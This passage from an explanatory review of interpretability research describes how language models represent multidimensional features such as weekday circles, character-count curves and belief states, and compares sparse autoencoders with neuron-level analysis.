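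In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on artificial mixtures of shapes like those described above. A single block explained 93–97% of the variation in a shape, compared with about 53% for a single TopK entry. The real networks they studied were image models, where blocks typically needed two to four dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained an SAE with 4,096 blocks of six directions each on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and compared it with three types of ordinary SAE that had the same total number of directions. For the ordinary SAEs, the table gives the best score among the three types on each measure.

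| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| How well GPT-2 predicts text from the reconstruction (100% = original activations) | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Main entries for a word's first letter inactive while another entry carries the letter | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of automatic text descriptions of entries or blocks | 88.4% | 83.2% |

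The third measure used a linear classifier trained on the output of the single block, or up to six ordinary entries, that best detected a family such as weekdays or colours. Blocks did much better on this measure, which is the strongest evidence that they keep a concept's values together. However, they gave a worse reconstruction and less accurate descriptions.

A block can also combine several concepts. One block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which lie in different regions of its six dimensions, so finding the block doesn't settle whether they are one feature or four. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found the opposite error, with some of their artificial features split between two blocks even when there were as many blocks as features. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. They also tried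 mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training did not match them to features of the right size, and several simple features could still share one block.

Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis described in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), change what an entry computes. An ordinary entry uses one dot product, while a bilinear entry can add or subtract the squares of several. For the weekday circle, a single entry can compute

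(cosine)² + (sine)² = 1

which is the same for all seven days and zero at the centre. One entry thus detects the whole circle. But squares discard the sign, so an activation and its exact opposite look identical. On a circle of twelve months centred on the origin, January and July are opposite each other, and no bilinear entry could tell them apart from the circle alone.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports that, in every layer tested of the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, entries combining several squares reconstructed the activations better than entries with only one square. The researchers did not test whether changing these entries changes the model's output.

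Another design, Hindupur and colleagues' SpaDE, compares each activation with stored points and uses the nearest ones. It separated artificial clusters that ordinary SAEs could not, but explained only about 62% of the variance on Llama 3.1 8B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* explains why such designs work poorly when features add up. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a colour, each stored point has to represent a combination, such as Tuesday with red. Seven days and seven colours then need 49 points, whereas an SAE that adds directions needs at most 14 of them.

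### When many local features are enough

Tiling is sometimes the right description. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B treats the weekdays largely as seven separate states. If that is right, seven entries, one per day, describe the model better than two axes do. An entry for years ending in the same digit may also reflect a structure the model uses, rather than just a fragment of a curve, because language models represent numbers on a circle with period 10. Neuroscientists have long described brains in similar terms. For example, place cells in the hippocampus each respond to one part of an animal's surroundings, and together they encode its position.

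The paper reporting the dilution result accepts that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, and asks only whether the SAE organises that geometry usefully. In its Llama experiments, adding more entries to the reconstructions did cover the curves piece by piece. But good overall reconstruction is only weak evidence that an SAE preserves any one concept. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance could lose much of a weekday circle that takes up a few of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers have to check the concept they care about separately.

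The arrangement matters most when people work with entries one at a time. Automatic labelling usually describes an entry from the texts that activate it. A label such as "Tuesday" is accurate when the circle is shattered, but when it is diluted, a label based on one entry's texts may describe a concept that doesn't exist. Labelling whole blocks isn't yet better, judging by the lower description scores in GPT-2.

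Comparing SAEs direction by direction can also make them look more different than they are. The individual directions of different types of SAE trained on the same layer of Llama matched only weakly, but the SAEs arranged the points of a given shape in very similar ways. Bilinear autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity shared 15–50% of their individual entries, while the subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar settings. Two models may therefore represent dates in the same way even if their dictionaries have different entries for dates, so researchers should compare the subspaces before concluding that the models differ.

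A monitor that measures only one direction of a multidimensional concept can miss some of its values. Suppose a monitor should flag every mention of a day of the week but measures only the cosine direction, with a threshold of 0.5. It would flag Sunday, Monday and Tuesday and miss the other four days. Measuring the length of the activation's projection onto the whole plane would catch all seven, since that length is 1 for each. This requires knowing the plane in advance, and it is uncertain how many dimensions to measure when the circle bends into further planes.

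## How far does the pattern extend beyond calendars, colours and numbers?

Days, colours and numbers all have names, so a model could learn their arrangement from how people use those names. Models also track quantities that aren't written in the text, such as the number of characters already in a line. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model must detect when a line is full to predict such text well.

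Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studies this skill in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose each line of a text holds at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more, including the space before it. That would make 51, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would need only four more and would fit.

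This is harder for a model than for a person, because a model isn't given the lengths of its tokens. It has to learn how many characters each token has, add them up since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku usually broke lines in the right places by the third line.

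### A curve for counting characters

After layer 1, a linear probe could predict the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, but the representation of the count takes up more than one dimension. The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, applied PCA, and needed six components to capture 95% of the variation. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and the count changes along the curve.

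The researchers explain this as a compromise. A separate direction for every count would take 150 dimensions. A single direction would take one, but with 150 evenly spaced positions along it, the activation for a full line would be far longer than the one for a new line, and transformers rescale activations in a way that removes much of the difference in length. A curve can keep all the activations about equally long and still separate neighbouring counts. The curve also ripples, as the month circle does. Word counts alone can explain the ripples for months, but the line-breaking study shows that ripples also arise whenever many points that should resemble only their neighbours have to fit into a few dimensions.

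Two experiments show that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. When the researchers removed it from one early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size. In the second experiment, they took the sentence about aluminum and replaced the count's position on the curve with the average position for other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

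### Rotating one curve onto another

The vector at each newline token encodes the width of the line it ends, on a similar curve. The model uses attention to compare the current count with that width. An attention head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and the larger their dot product, the more weight the head gives to that earlier token. The researchers found heads whose weights rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the last newline when the line is nearly full.

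A simplified version shows why this needs more than one dimension. Suppose a count of c characters lies at an angle of 2c degrees on one circle and 10c degrees on a second, and line widths use the same code. A head that detects when eight characters remain rotates the count forward by eight characters, or 16 degrees on the first circle and 80 on the second. The table gives its scores for a line width of 50. The second column shows what a one-dimensional code would give, where the dot product is the count times the width.

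| Characters so far | Characters left | One-dimensional code | Rotated, first circle only | Rotated, average of both circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 30 | 20 | 1,500 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 38 | 12 | 1,900 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 42 | 8 | 2,100 | 1 | 1 |
| 46 | 4 | 2,300 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The one-dimensional score keeps rising as the line fills up, with no peak at the boundary. It would also be 4,200 for 42 characters in a line of 100, although that line is less than half full. The rotated score peaks when eight characters remain, whatever the line width. Fourier components capture at most 10% less of the variation in Haiku's real curve than the same number of principal components, so treating the curve as made of exact circles is a fairly close simplification.

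The table also shows the weakness of using one head, which gives the same score for 4 and 12 remaining characters. One of Haiku's heads likewise responds almost identically to 5 and 17. To tell such counts apart, the model uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Their outputs add up to a new curve for the number of characters left, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variation. Removing these two dimensions again did the most harm where a line break came next, and changing the position within them changed the model's decision.

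Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Suppose the first coordinate is the space left and the second is the word's length, counting the blank before it. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" gives (8, 9) and "tin" gives (8, 4). The dot product with (1, −1) is −1 for "aluminum", which doesn't fit, and 4 for "tin", which does. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the model would only have their sum, and a sum of 17 could mean 9 characters in a space of 8, which don't fit, or 8 characters in a space of 9, which do. Because the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, one flat boundary can separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't. On real text, a three-dimensional version of this boundary scored a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the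 time. Some of the errors arise because the model doesn't always guess the next word correctly.

Llama 3.1 8B encodes the month on its calendar circle but doesn't use the circle to add. In Haiku, the heads that combine the two inputs work directly with the coordinates of the curves, which makes Haiku the clearest case of a large language model computing with a multidimensional feature. The evidence for the rotation comes from the heads' weights. The patching experiments show that the positions on the curves matter, but they would have given the same result if the heads compared those positions in some other way.

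### Making the model miscount

The researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous newline, which marks where the line began. In git diffs, which show changes to code, a pair of at signs (@@) can mark where counting should restart, and the researchers noticed that these heads attend to it too. When they inserted @@ into the sentence about aluminum without changing the length of the line, the heads split their attention between the newline and the at signs, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

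They also tried 180 different pairs of characters. Haiku had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this moderately, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly programming symbols, lowered it much more. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. This makes the explanation more convincing than a good fit alone would, because it pointed to an otherwise unexpected error.

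### Ten features or one curve

The researchers first used probes and patching to look for a single direction rather than a curve, and this went badly. They didn't know that the model represents the line width separately from the character count, and they didn't expect to find the width only at newline tokens. They made progress with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, whose dictionary had 10 million entries.

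Ten of these entries track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and entries for later positions cover wider ranges. About two are active at a time. Blending neighbouring entries reproduces all 150 average activations well, though the resulting curve has slight kinks at the entries. Apart from the crosscoder's reconstruction error, a position on the curve therefore gives the same information about the count as a list of which entries are active and how strongly.

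Training the crosscoder finds the entries automatically, even for quantities that nobody thought to look for, but it splits the mechanism into many small pieces, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". If ten entries for the count interact with ten for the width, there are 100 interactions to explain, whereas the geometric description needs one rotation. The geometric description is simpler, but someone has to work out first which quantity varies along the curve. That took the researchers a lot of time even for character counts, which are easy to measure, and they expect it to be much harder for concepts without an obvious scale.

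Crosscoder dictionaries of different sizes had entries with very similar ranges, so the larger ones did not cut the curve into ever finer pieces, despite the worry that they would. Some entries did split in another way, with separate versions for lines of different widths.

### The same curve in open models

Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the study on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, the table gives the share of line breaks it predicted, the best result of a linear probe for the character count, and the share of the variation between average activations that lies in three dimensions.

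| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variation in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (Small to XL for accuracy) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |

The models that were better at the task mostly had smooth curves in the right order, while GPT-2's curve was much less regular. GPT-2 XL did far worse than the smaller Pythia 410M, so size doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more, especially how much of it has fixed-width lines. The probe works about equally well on both Pythia models, but the smaller one misses nearly twice as many line breaks, so counting is not enough, and the smaller model may have trouble with a later step.

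This confirms that the counting curve is not peculiar to Haiku, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the mechanism. T-Tech describes its probes as correlational, and all the documents had the same line width, so the experiments couldn't show how a model compares its count with different widths. Unlike in Haiku, the count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, not in the first two, and three dimensions were nearly always enough.

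### Beliefs about a hidden state

A model that predicts text often has to infer something the text doesn't state, such as who is speaking or what kind of document it is. Suppose one of three machines, X, Y or Z, is producing a sequence of letters. Each machine prints its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. Before any letters appear, each machine has a probability of 1/3. After an "x", the probabilities are 0.8 for X and 0.1 each for Y and Z. If a "y" follows, they become 0.47 each for X and Y and 0.06 for Z.

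Such a set of probabilities is called a belief state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they need only two dimensions, and every possible belief state lies in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one machine, and the midpoint of each edge represents an even split between two.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states, where the state can also change between tokens. For one process with three states, theory predicts that the reachable beliefs, meaning the probabilities assigned to the three states, form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear map from the networks' activations to these probabilities recovered the fractal, although the networks were trained only to predict the next token.

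The triangle is a good example of an irreducible feature. If two coordinates are independent, the highest value of one must sometimes occur with the highest value of the other, so the points must have a rectangular outline. A triangle can't meet that condition, however the axes are rotated. Positions between its corners also have a definite meaning, while positions between weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B seem not to.

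The hidden states in these experiments were artificial, and the networks were small. Sarfati and colleagues come closer to ordinary models in *The Shape of Beliefs*. The curve they found for the mean of a normal distribution also represents a belief, because the language model has to infer the mean from the numbers in its prompt. It is harder to test whether models hold beliefs about speakers or types of document in the same form, because nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for ordinary text.

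### Categories within categories

Categories have a different, nested structure, in which a robin is a bird, a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues proposed that a model builds a narrower concept by adding a perpendicular arrow to the broader one. "Bird" would be the arrow for "animal" plus an arrow that distinguishes birds from other animals. Steering from bird to fish would then change the kind of animal without making the text any less about animals.

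The perpendicular arrows may be a by-product of word counts. Nava and Wyart applied the same test to embeddings that they calculated from a simple rule, in which words co-occur less the further apart they are in the hierarchy. The added arrows came out nearly perpendicular to the broader ones, as they do in Gemma. A small example helps to explain why. Suppose the table of co-occurrence gives 1 for each word with itself, 0.5 for bird and fish, 0.5 for flower and tree, and 0.2 for any animal with any plant. Take the arrow for "animal" to be the average of the bird and fish arrows. The arrow from "animal" to "bird" is then half of (bird − fish), and its dot product with "animal" is

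¼ (bird − fish) · (bird + fish) = ¼ (1 − 1) = 0

The two are perpendicular because the arrows for bird and fish have the same length. The broad categories take up the largest components because, in the same table, the pattern that gives +1 to both plants and −1 to both animals has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1, while the one that separates flower from tree has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

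Real embeddings are noisier. Nava and Wyart sampled many small hierarchies from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that the predicted components matched those of word2vec and Gemma 2B much better than when they shuffled the words. In Gemma, they tested only the vectors used to score output words, so the result gives little evidence about the model's intermediate activations.

Hierarchies are weaker evidence for multidimensional features than beliefs or character counts. Their geometry spans many dimensions, but adding one-dimensional features such as "animal" and "bird" can produce it. The superposition hypothesis already allows for this, as long as it doesn't require related features to be independent.

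### How common are multidimensional features?

Estimates differ widely, largely because researchers search in different ways. Engels and colleagues found only weekdays and months among the clusters of SAE entries they inspected in Mistral 7B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls curved shapes "ubiquitous" in the activations of language models, based on those it found in Llama 3.1 8B.

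The first search probably missed many cases, because it depended on SAE entries pointing in similar directions and its measures of reducibility covered only planes. A six-dimensional curve like the one for character counts might not have stood out. The second approach favoured finding curves, because the researchers chose concepts that vary along a scale, wrote prompts in which little else changed, and then looked at the main directions of variation. They found a curve for each concept they tried, but since they selected the concepts, the results don't show what share of all concepts has one.

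Most quantities and cycles that people write about probably form curves, since word counts alone can produce them. But most concepts a model represents are neither quantities nor cycles. The Golden Gate Bridge or a particular person's name has no scale to vary along, so a single direction remains a natural description. Multidimensional features are therefore probably a minority of all features, though this is a guess based on the kinds of concept involved.

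A count of features could also understate the importance of multidimensional ones. In text with fixed-width lines, a model uses the number of characters so far in the line at every token, but it may use the feature for a rare name only once in millions of tokens. A few multidimensional features could therefore be involved in a large share of the model's computation.

Some other evidence for complex geometry can be explained without multidimensional features. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the activations for about 1,000 words change when a prompt asks the model to think of something related to each word, such as the feelings it evokes. If the activations for every word changed in the same way, one direction would describe the change. Across models from six families, the leading direction explained only 7% to 15%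 of the variation. The prompt could produce this result by turning on a different mixture of one-dimensional features for each word.

### Do single neurons with one job contradict this?

In late 2026, several studies argued that researchers can understand models one neuron at a time. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reported a preliminary audit at Goodfire of Qwen3 32B. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

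More formal tests point the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the name "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a Qwen3.6 model have a single role or one that clearly dominates, though some have several. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

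These results count against the idea from early work on superposition that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. They are compatible with multidimensional features, because a neuron responds to one direction of the residual stream even if the concept spans several. A neuron can pick out a single day on the weekday circle, as a linear probe for Tuesday does, and so respond to only one concept. Seven such neurons would cover the circle, but an accurate label for each would not mention the circle.

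The 28 neurons that add numbers in Llama 3.1 8B show how labelling neurons one at a time can miss what they do together. Each label could be correct, but the model's answer depends on the direction in which the neurons' outputs add up. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises a similar concern that researchers may understand some of what each neuron does and still miss what a combination of them does.

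A complete list of neuron labels would also leave out what attention heads do. In Haiku, heads in the first two layers build most of the character count, and other heads compare it with the line width.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to fit the findings together. She expects models to pack many features into few dimensions in the residual stream, where dimensions are limited, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, we should see little superposition in the neurons and crowded, curved representations in the residual stream. Her argument rests partly on toy models, so it is more a proposal than a result.

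The neuron studies could also help determine how common multidimensional features are. Sorting all of a model's neurons by the subspace they write to, as Feucht and colleagues did for addition in one layer, would show how many of the neurons' seemingly separate functions belong to a shared curve.
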